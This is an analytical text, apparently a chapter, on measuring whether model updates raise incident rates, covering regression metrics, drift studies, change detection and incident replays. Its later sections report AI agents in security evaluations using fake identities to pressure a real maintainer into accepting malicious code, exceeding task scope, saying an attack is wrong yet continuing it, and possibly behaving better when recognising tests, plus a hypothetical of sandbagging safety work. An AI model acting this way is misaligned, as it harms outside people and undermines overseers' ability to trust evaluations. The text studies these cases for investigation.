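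*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the *negative flip rate* as the number of negative flips divided by the total number of items, here 40/1,000, or 4%. Some researchers divide by the number of items the old version got right, which gives 40/800, or 5%, so rates from different studies may not be comparable. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a third measure, the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips. Here it is 40/140, so the company could have avoided 29% of the new version's errors by keeping the old version.

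Going back to the old version would repair 40 answers but break 100. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) also found that when models that judge search results had been successfully upgraded, returning to the old version could break substantially more answers than the upgrade had. A rollback prompted by one kind of incident may therefore bring back others.

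Real updates produce many negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates within families of open models. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but on a set of 164 programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. The old versions had solved between 43 and 125. In one negative flip, on a trivia question, an old Qwen model named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, which the answer key counted as correct, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

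Sheng and Lu also tested whether a company could predict the flips and send the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they examined closely showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because the old model also got some answers wrong that the new one would have got right.

Some flips happen without an update because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If 4% of answers switched between right and wrong when the team asked the same version twice, the team could expect about 20 of the 40 negative flips in the example without any update. Sheng and Lu avoided this by making each model always pick its most probable next word, but that makes the test less like ordinary use, where most products allow some randomness.

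The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution*, moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 caused regressions on 4.8% of items with one prompt and 11.5% with another that made the model follow a rigid series of steps. A negative flip rate therefore describes a pair of models with a particular prompt. The best prompt for investigating an incident is the one the product was using at the time.

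### Listing what got worse

In the health example, someone had already labelled the dose questions, but an investigator often doesn't know which kinds of input to examine. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to find the relevant kinds and publish the results as a list of what improved and what deteriorated.

Their software first groups similar inputs on which the two versions' performance differs in a similar way. A person gives each group a name, such as "black and white photos", and checks whether it fits a sample of the inputs. Users can then search the list of groups for the kinds of input that matter to them.

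Eyuboglu and colleagues applied this method to six updates, three of them to services that label the contents of images. They found 63 cases in which an image service had become significantly worse at some kind of picture. Google's service improved on average between November 2020 and February 2022, but its accuracy at detecting stop signs fell by more than 60 percentage points. Its accuracy at detecting people in black and white photos fell by 17.7 points, which would matter to a newspaper searching its archive.

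The evidence for language models was weaker. After OpenAI updated GPT-3, its answers improved on 21.2% of questions and got worse on 14%. Across the three language models, the researchers found 11 apparent declines on particular groups of questions, but the groups were too small for the declines to be statistically significant. Basketball, the worst group for GPT-3, had only 57 questions.

Such a list is also incomplete. The groups that Eyuboglu and colleagues named explained only 5% to 17% of the variation in how the image services' performance changed. Software that searches for differences will also find some that are due to chance, so it is safer to find the groups in one half of the data and measure them in the other.

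An incident investigator can use a ChangeList to predict which topics should see more incidents, as in the earlier medical-advice example.

### ChatGPT in the spring of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known comparison of versions. The researchers sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had become worse, and the study seemed to confirm it.

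One task was to decide whether a number was prime. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the models on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task, and only the guess had changed.

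Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about programming. The June version tended to add text around its code, and the study counted such answers as failures because they would not run as written. Nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's *capability* (what it can do) from its *behaviour* (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Later training can change behaviour drastically while leaving capability intact.

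Chen and colleagues' revised study used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who had excluded composites with small factors. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and more than half of the composites in their range are even and can be recognised from the last digit alone. The March version of GPT-4 could apparently recognise many easy composites even if it guessed on the hard ones.

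The revised study also suggests why the score fell. The prompt asked GPT-4 to think step by step. In March this instruction raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but in June it made almost no difference, because the model did not follow it and answered only yes or no. The average response shrank from 638 characters to about four. This supports the view that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but it does not show whether the model could still have reasoned through the problem with a different prompt.

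Incidents depend on how a model behaves, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that users can suffer whether the model has lost an ability or only changed its behaviour, since a product may stop working in both cases. The difference matters more for the remedy. If the company can restore the old behaviour with a new prompt, it may not need to replace the model.

Later work has improved on the 2023 study by measuring harmful behaviour directly and by estimating how much a score varies when nothing has changed.

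### Persuasion attempts by three versions of Gemini

*It's the Thought that Counts*, which found the large drop in harmful persuasion by Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed the model to persuade a simulated user of a harmful statement. GPT-4o played the user, who mostly disbelieved the statement at first. GPT-4o also judged whether each of Gemini's messages attempted to persuade.

The researchers tested preview versions of Google's model from 25 March and 6 May 2025 and the general release of 17 June. The May version made attempts very often on extreme topics. The June version's attempt rate was about 50 percentage points lower in two categories, physical violence and the sexual assault of minors. The researchers had told Google about the earlier results and gave their own work part of the credit for the drop, but the scores can't show why the model changed.

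A drop that large is hard to explain by chance. The test has 20 statements in each category, so 50 points is ten statements. If ten results changed from an attempt to no attempt and none changed the other way, chance would produce a result this one-sided about once in 500 comparisons. Smaller differences would be much less certain, particularly if the judge changed between versions. With GPT-4o as the persuader, the measured rate on harmful topics ranged from 56% to 74%, depending on which models played the judge and the user.

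Google's cloud service withdrew the older versions as new ones arrived. A team that starts testing only after an incident may find that the version involved is no longer available, so someone has to run the tests, or at least save the model, before it is retired.

### An instrument with a stated precision

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) notes that earlier studies of deployed models did not state how small a change they could have detected. He built a test for changes in a model's stable tendencies to behave in certain ways, which he calls its disposition, and he states the smallest change the test can detect. One part uses 30 questions, each in six wordings, to measure self-interest, meaning whether the model seeks more resources or influence than its task requires.

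Every model answers every question twice. The true difference between the two rounds is zero, so any measured difference is noise. The 95% interval for the difference in self-interest wrongly excluded zero for two of the 40 versions and configurations, which is the expected 5%. Kaplan treats the six wordings of a question as one piece of evidence, because a model that fails one wording is likely to fail the others.

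The smallest change the test can detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. That was about 3 percentage points for the open model Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on. It was 6.5 to 11 points with reasoning off, or with a small Llama model, because the answers varied more. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions.

To check that the test could find a real change, Kaplan retrained Qwen on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The table shows the change in how often the model gave an acceptable answer on self-interest, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice:

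| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, a tester who left reasoning on would have found nothing, although the same weights behaved 30 points worse with reasoning off. If a company released such a model and later switched off its reasoning to save money, incidents might rise at once, and an investigator would find that only a setting had changed. Both the setting and the weights would be causes, since switching off reasoning in a model with sound weights could have done little harm.

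An earlier trial by Kaplan covered seven kinds of misalignment. Two of them shifted clearly, but the overall score did not change, so an average can hide a change in disposition just as it can hide negative flips.

The instrument was tested on an easier problem than an investigation would present. Kaplan caused the drift deliberately in two small open models, whereas a company's update may change many behaviours slightly. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results but could not rule it out.

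### Audits of live products

Testing a finished product also tests its search tools and filters, which is closer to what users experience but makes it harder to isolate the model. For example, the New York Times asked the AI start-up Oumi to test Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Oumi entered questions with known answers into Google Search in late 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the summaries, and again in early 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

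The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the test covered 4,326 searches and that the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But it also reports that the linked sources failed to support 56% of the correct answers in the second round, up from 37% in the first. Multiplying these figures suggests that the share of answers both correct and supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Oumi's own figure for the second round is 39%.

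The upgrade therefore made the summaries better or worse depending on which failure causes harm. Readers who accept a summary benefit from the higher accuracy, but those who check the links will more often be unable to confirm what it says.

Google said the study had "serious holes", that its questions were unlike real searches, and that some of the listed answers were wrong. Both rounds used the same questions, so these problems affect the scores themselves more than the change between them. The web and Google's choice of sources could also have changed over the winter, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. Oumi also had to assume that Gemini saw only the passages its links pointed to. If Gemini 3 drew more on other parts of the same pages, Oumi would have counted more claims as unsupported even if none were made up. Oumi measured support with its own model, whose technology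 it sells, after checking a small sample by hand.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. Its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) says that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

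| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Remainder | 51% | 65% |

The remainder should mostly be answers that corrected the claim, and The Decoder notes that such corrections became more common. The share of answers with a false claim rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%. If the chatbots had begun to answer every question but kept the 26% error rate, that would account for 8 points of the 17-point rise in false claims across all questions.

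Web search may explain much of the rest. NewsGuard thinks the chatbots now find false claims on unreliable sites, some of which propagandists set up for that purpose. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that the companies changed both web access and the models' willingness to answer. The companies also replaced models during the year, so the series can't show how much new weights contributed. To find out, a tester would have to run the old and new models with search on and off.

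The questions change as well. NewsGuard (2025) took its June claims from that month's news, including the war between Israel and Iran, and recorded a failure rate of 40%. False stories can spread before reliable reports exist, so identical models may score worse in a month with a fast-moving war. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* for January 2026 gives a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots on ten claims. With only ten claims, one unusually convincing hoax can noticeably change the rate.

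NewsGuard could estimate this effect from its own data, because the May 2026 edition of the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* again lists ChatGPT-5.2, with ten claims. If the same model's score differs greatly between January and May, differences of that size between models may also come from the news. Repeating some old claims in every round would help too, although chatbots may do better on them because fact-checkers have had time to publish corrections.

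NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. That result can't extend NewsGuard's series because the two tests cover different kinds of claim, even though NewsGuard researchers helped write NPR's questions.

### Detecting unannounced changes

Repeated tests can also reveal changes that a provider has not announced. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two rounds of a test that measures how a model responds to a user who is becoming delusional. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In early October, under the same API name, helpful behaviour exceeded harmful behaviour by a similar factor.

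Different teams ran the two rounds, so a difference in method might have contributed. But GPT-4o's results were about the same in both rounds, which makes that explanation less likely. GPT-4o serves as the control here, like the unchanged chatbot in a difference-in-differences study.

Running a full behavioural test every day would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes a much cheaper check, which uses the probabilities that some APIs report for the most likely next tokens. The tester sends one short prompt repeatedly and records the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Most ways of modifying a model alter many of its weights, so these probabilities are likely to change slightly even if the prompt is unrelated to the modification.

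Suppose the probability that a reply begins with "Yes" falls from 62% to 58%. A tester who can see the probabilities may notice the drop after a few requests, if they normally vary by much less than that. A tester who sees only the replies would need about 2,350 from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If an API doesn't return output probabilities, testers can compare the text of its replies. *You've Changed* (2025) measures features of many replies and applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 200 replies in each sample, the gap must exceed about 0.136 to be significant at the 5% level. If the gap between the old and new versions is 0.4 on some feature, such as length, the test will easily detect a complete switch. If only 20% of requests go to the new version, the expected gap is 0.08, and each sample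 would need about 580 replies for a gap of that size to reach the threshold.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that the weights are the same or that they differ. A test can therefore raise a false alarm or miss a real change. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would mean about one every three years, but the test would miss more small changes unless it used more data.

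Even a correct alarm does not identify the cause. A new system prompt, a different kind of chip or a routing error can alter the probabilities while the weights stay the same. Most changes are also harmless. The alarms still give investigators a list of possible change dates that doesn't depend on when incidents rose. Investigators can run a full behavioural test after each alarm and check whether incidents shifted at the same time.

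### Whether worse scores predict more incidents

These tests count bad answers, and the step from bad answers to incidents is the least certain part of the argument. *It's the Thought that Counts* says more work is needed to learn how persuasion attempts in its simulations translate into influence on real people. A model whose attempt rate is 50 percentage points lower in the test is probably safer for a user who asks for such material, but few users may ask, and a filter may already stop those who do.

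A score may fail to predict incidents partly because incidents are so rare. In the invented chatbot example, the new model caused 36 incidents per million conversations. In 500 typical conversations, a tester would expect 0.018 incidents, so the test would almost certainly find none under either version. Even after 500 harmless answers, the true rate of harmful ones could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 per million. Testers therefore have to choose unusually risky prompts, and the resulting score depends on which risks they thought of.

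A score also has to reflect how people use the product. The expected number of incidents per conversation is roughly

$$\sum_c s_c\, f_c\, h_c$$

where $s_c$ is the share of conversations on topic $c$, $f_c$ is the failure rate in tests on that topic, and $h_c$ is the chance that a failure leads to an incident. In the health example, suppose 10% of conversations concern doses, one wrong dose in 1,000 causes an incident, and other errors are harmless. The new version would raise incidents from 10 to 25 per million conversations, although its overall accuracy had improved from 80% to 86%. The score for dose questions would have predicted the rise. If pharmacists checked every dose, $h_c$ might be close to zero and neither version would cause many incidents.

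In the cases described earlier, test results sometimes matched what happened in use and sometimes did not. OpenAI's tests on fixed questions looked good before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and Anthropic's tests missed faults in Claude Code that users noticed. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 that October, however, clinicians found fewer undesired answers in tests, and OpenAI estimated that they also became less common in live conversations. OpenAI had also rerouted sensitive conversations and added safeguards, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the tests predicted the improvement.

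Failure reports from users are hard to compare with test scores. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) sorted the problems that users of open models had reported. Incorrect behaviour accounted for 20.8% of 245 reports for the original Qwen and 40.1% of 247 for the later Qwen2.5. The increase may not mean that the model got worse, because crashes had dominated the earlier reports, and people whose software no longer crashes can notice subtler faults. The reports also can't be used to calculate how often each model failed, because nobody knows how much people used it.

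A company with complete records could directly test whether the test score and the incident rate moved together by comparing how much each changed with every past update. Most companies would have few updates to compare. With five, the correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, and with ten, 0.63. Splitting each update by topic would provide more comparisons, though topics within one update are not fully independent. The company should also record its predictions before it looks at the incidents, since with enough tests, one will match the incident record by chance.

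## Replaying an incident with a different model

A replay puts a model into a situation that has already led to harm, or nearly did, while a test measures how a model handles situations someone thought of in advance. If the original model repeats the harmful action in most replays and another model rarely takes it, something about the original model was probably a cause.

### How to run a replay

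1. Pick a point in the record shortly before the harmful action, and restore everything the model had received by then.
2. Run the original model from that point many times and count how often it repeats the harm.
3. Replace the model, keep the system prompt, settings and tools the same, and run the new model equally often.
4. Grade every outcome by the same rule, ideally without knowing which model produced it, and compare the two rates.

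Replaying an incident many times matters because a model can act differently each time. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, an unreleased research model stopped attacking a system once it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Someone who read only the original record would have thought the model was more cautious than it was.

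The number of replays needed depends on the rates being compared. To have an 80% chance of telling a 40% rate from a 20% rate, an investigator needs about 80 replays of each model. Telling a 2% rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 replays of each.

To replay an incident, the company must have kept the old model and logged the exact model version, the system prompt, the conversation, any stored memories, the settings, and the tools and everything they returned. If a long task makes the conversation too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, which is called *compaction*. The investigator needs that summary because the model was working from it.

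Tools are the hardest part to keep the same. Recorded results no longer suffice once the new model does something the old one did not, and letting the new model act on live systems could cause a second incident. Investigators can instead have another language model make up plausible results, but then the replay is only as accurate as the simulation. The theorem on combining logs with simulation assumes that the simulation is accurate.

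### The AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in some runs went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

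| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 21% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. So few cases call for an exact calculation. If the choice of model made no difference, the 10 bad runs would be a random draw from the 78 runs of these two models. The chance that at least nine of them would belong to Mythos 5 is

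$$\frac{\binom{43}{9}\binom{35}{1}+\binom{43}{10}\binom{35}{0}}{\binom{78}{10}} \approx 0.017$$

Adding the equally unlikely results in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.020. The runs were neither independent nor alike, but the calculation assumes they were both, so the evidence that Mythos 5 was more prone to such behaviour is less reliable than this fairly strong-looking result suggests.

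One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had. If two did, excluding them leaves 7 of 41 against 1 of 35 and raises the p-value to 0.06. If four did, excluding them raises it to 0.20.

Some task prompts were also faulty. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, and Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such a prompt. That count is separate from the nine runs in the table. If six of the nine had faulty prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol never received one, the comparison under sound prompts would be 3 of 33 runs for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for Sol, a difference that chance could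 easily produce. Faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also found the behaviour in some runs with correct instructions.

The runs came from two simulated networks, an established one and a new one. If Mythos 5 did more of its runs on the harder network, that might explain part of the gap. An analyst with the full records could compare the models separately for each network and type of prompt, although ten bad runs would leave few in each group. AISI also had not planned to compare these two models. Anyone who picks the worst of seven models after seeing the results will find a large gap more often than the p-value implies.

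AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and changes to the design of the tests. Those changes were necessary, but a newer model would now face a different deployment, so running it through the same evaluation and comparing the results with July's would not settle the question. A replay can restore the old conditions in a simulation.

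### Changing what the model knows

In October 2026, AISI researchers published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026). They went back to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, had the software compact the transcript, edited the summary, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools and no internet access.

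The researchers had to correct the summary before using it. Mythos 5 had been referring to the real people it was targeting as "personas", and the summary repeated this. A different model given the same text would have started with the same mistake, and the replay would have partly measured how much that model relied on its predecessor's notes. The researchers replaced such wording with neutral descriptions in every experiment.

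They then added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. For each of ten models, they ran 25 replays at every even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, or 225 replays per model.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with every clarification in place, so its true rate in that situation is probably above 86%. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still continued in 3 of those 25 replays. Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. Across all ten models, 42% of the replays ended with the model attacking or preparing to attack.

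The researchers also paused the task and questioned the models. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked as often as before. Five other models often did the same, although for three of them the gap between what they said and what they did largely disappeared when the question was whether the maintainer was real. An investigator who replaced the model and only asked the new one what it thought of the attack could badly underestimate the risk.

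These edits help separate the model's effect from that of its deployment. Better information about the target would not have stopped Mythos 5, so a gap in its information can't be the main cause. An explicit prohibition usually stopped it, and AISI acknowledges that it had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or acting through the open internet. The missing instruction was probably also a cause, although Opus 5.5 did not need that instruction in these replays.

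### One misconfiguration, four Claude models

Anthropic's own incidents came closer than AISI's to a comparison of model versions under the same fault. Four Claude models acted against real systems during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an early version of Opus 4.6 and the unreleased research model. Each prompt said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable.

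Four different models went wrong under the same fault, so replacing one with another would not reliably have prevented an incident. That points to a problem in the deployment, whatever share of the blame belongs to the tests' designers. But the incidents don't show how dangerous each model was. The challenges differed, and calculating a model's rate of misuse would also require the number of runs in which it could have reached the internet and did not misuse it. Anthropic's first search also missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which the company found only when assembling more transcripts for an outside review.

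Edited replays showed that similar conduct had different causes. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. This table shows how often it went on to engage with the target when Anthropic changed what it saw:

| Added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 engaged the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
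| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Most of the activity that remained after the notice was reading rather than attacking. Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. Mythos 5 mostly said that its surroundings were simulated. Stronger evidence that they were real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays in both cases. It abandoned its original route only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet. A clear notice about permission might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident but done little about the Mythos 5 incident.

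Anthropic also put nine models into the decisive moments of three incidents and recorded whether each one held back on its next turn. The results varied so widely by incident that ranking the models on a single incident would have been misleading. Opus 5, a later model, held back every time in the Mythos 5 incident, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 incident, and almost never in the research model incident. Mythos 5.1, also a later model, held back in roughly 75% to 85% of replays of each incident.

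In each case, the model from the original incident did worst or close to worst. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays of its own incident, and Opus 4.7 in about 17%. Part of this may come from how investigators choose what to replay. If every model handles a few situations badly, and investigators replay only those in which the old model failed, its replacement will tend to look safer even if the two models are equally dangerous overall. To correct for this, investigators would also have to replay the replacement's incidents with the old model.

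The results also depend on where the replay starts. In some replays, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. Its own recent actions apparently made it more likely to continue. A new model that takes over mid-attack is influenced in the same way by another model's actions, and might never have started the attack itself. For this reason, Anthropic warns that one-turn replays are unreliable guides to a model's own tendencies, and it also ran complete simulations from the beginning.

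### A hundred new scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. They generated 100 simulated scenarios in which a model must solve a hacking exercise, given a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
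| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

These results are much stronger evidence of a model-level cause than the July counts. All the models faced the same 100 scenarios, nothing could carry over from one run to the next, and a gap between 60% and 7% over hundreds of runs is too large to be luck. The ratio between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is about 9, close to the ratio of 7 in the original incident, although the July figures counted a wider range of actions.

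Several of the lower figures are uncertain. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, which were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. Its true attack rate could still be as high as about 1% if all the attempts were independent, or 3% if attempts at the same scenario always turned out the same way. Opus 4.8 ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often if it had been able to continue.

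A low rate can also reflect a lack of skill. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not go through with an attack, the main reason in their chain of thought was that it looked impractical. For Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, it was mostly that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5's might rise if attacking became easier.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models became worse with each version, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI ran the tests before Astra's public release, so companies can use scenarios based on one model's incident to screen another model before anyone depends on it.

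The gaps were smaller in Anthropic's simulated reconstruction, where Mythos 5 caused severe harm in roughly 80% of runs and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and the language model running its simulation actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 was the worst model in both sets of results, but the size of its successors' improvement differed greatly. Mythos 5 was about 60 times as likely as Opus 5 to attack in AISI's results, but less than three times as likely to cause severe harm in Anthropic's.

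### Better training or better recognition of tests

Anthropic and AISI both found that newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about the reason. Anthropic suggests that improved training contributed. AISI cannot rule out *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, which could make a model behave better in tests but not elsewhere.

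Anthropic bases its case partly on Mythos 5, which it trained in two versions. One included a few early exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model for accepting failure. The other left out these exercises and had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. It did slightly worse on alignment tests at the time, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

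Anthropic later tested the explanation more directly by taking a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continuing to train it with a broader set of these exercises. It then scored both models from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, on how far they twisted evidence to justify a preferred action. The copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Since both came from the same half-trained model, this is a much cleaner comparison than one between two finished models. But the score measures reasoning rather than attacks, and the extra exercises may also have made the copy better at recognising tests.

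AISI's doubt comes from what the models wrote while they worked. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but it identified one in 45% of its answers when the researchers asked about the purpose afterwards. Both figures were much higher for the later Claude models. The difference between the two measures matters because a model might be able to recognise a test and still not think about it while working. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, between a model's ability to tell tests from real use and its tendency to do so.

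For awareness to explain the whole improvement, the models would have to recognise the test in almost every run. Suppose Opus 5 never attacks when it recognises the test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5, in 60% of runs. To attack in only 1% of runs overall, it would have to recognise the test in about 98% of them, and Mythos 5.1 in 99.5%. If the true rates are lower, training or something else must account for part of the drop. The models' written reasoning can't establish the true rates, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

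Anthropic's results for older models also suggest that awareness is not the full explanation. In its simulated exercise, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 caused severe harm in 21% to 27% of runs, slightly less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 may have been an unusually bad model between two more ordinary generations, which fits Anthropic's account of the missing exercises. But the older models were less capable and may have failed where Mythos 5 succeeded.

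A model may instead be more willing to attack if it realises its surroundings are simulated, because it may conclude that nobody would be hurt. In Anthropic's simulation, every run with severe harm involved a model that correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. AISI still counts such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also described real people as fake.

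To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to change evaluation awareness themselves instead of only measuring it. They could run Mythos 5 and a newer model through the same scenarios twice, once as before and once with awareness suppressed. One way to suppress it is to weaken the internal activity that represents "this is a test" while the model runs. Another is to build the scenarios from records of real work, so that nothing gives the test away. These invented results show what each explanation predicts:

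| Attack rate | Mythos 5 | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios as before | 60% | 1% |
| Awareness suppressed, if training explains the drop | 61% | 2% |
| Awareness suppressed, if awareness explains it | 61% | 60% |
| Awareness suppressed, if each explains about half | 61% | 31% |

The researchers would need to check that the newer model had stopped recognising the test and that they had not damaged its judgement. As a control, they could weaken some unrelated internal activity by the same amount. They would also need both models to believe equally strongly that the world is simulated, since that belief can raise the attack rate. It would be better still to use the two versions that Anthropic trained from the same half-finished model, because they differ far less than two separate releases do.

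### The same work under two descriptions

Researchers can also vary how they describe a task to help show whether a new model has become less able or only less willing to do it. Suppose a company suspects that its new model quietly does worse work on safety research. The company could give the old and new models matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable.

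These invented results show the share of graded items that each model completed:

| Model | Described as safety research | Described as capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 45% | 45% |
| New model | 40% | 50% |
| Change | −5 points | +5 points |

$$(40 - 45) - (50 - 45) = -10 \text{ percentage points}$$

Difference-in-differences puts the effect at 10 points. Scores on the safety tasks fell by only 5 points because a general improvement in coding offset the other 5. The old model scored equally on both sets of tasks, so the safety description is unlikely to have made the tasks harder for models in general.

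With 1,000 independent items for each combination of model and description, the interval would run from about −16 to −4 points.

If both models had the same tools and instructions, the calculation attributes the gap to the change of version, but it doesn't show what in the new model produced the gap. Repeating the comparison on copies of the model saved during training could narrow down when the gap appeared. Training two copies from that point with different exercises, as Anthropic did, could then test what caused it.

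## What a model effect says about responsibility

Even when an investigator has dealt with the confounders and shown that a new model raised the number of incidents, the size of the effect is not enough to decide what the company should fix or, if the case goes to court, who should pay. The model may have caused harm only in combination with something else.

In this invented example, a company measures incidents per million conversations for two models, with and without a safeguard that checks answers before users see them:

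| | Safeguard on | Safeguard off |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 1 |
| New model | 1 | 20 |

The company was running the new model with the safeguard off. Either going back to the old model or switching the safeguard on would cut the rate from 20 to 1. Both the model and the deployment caused the excess, as in the earlier example of a new model and a new prompt.

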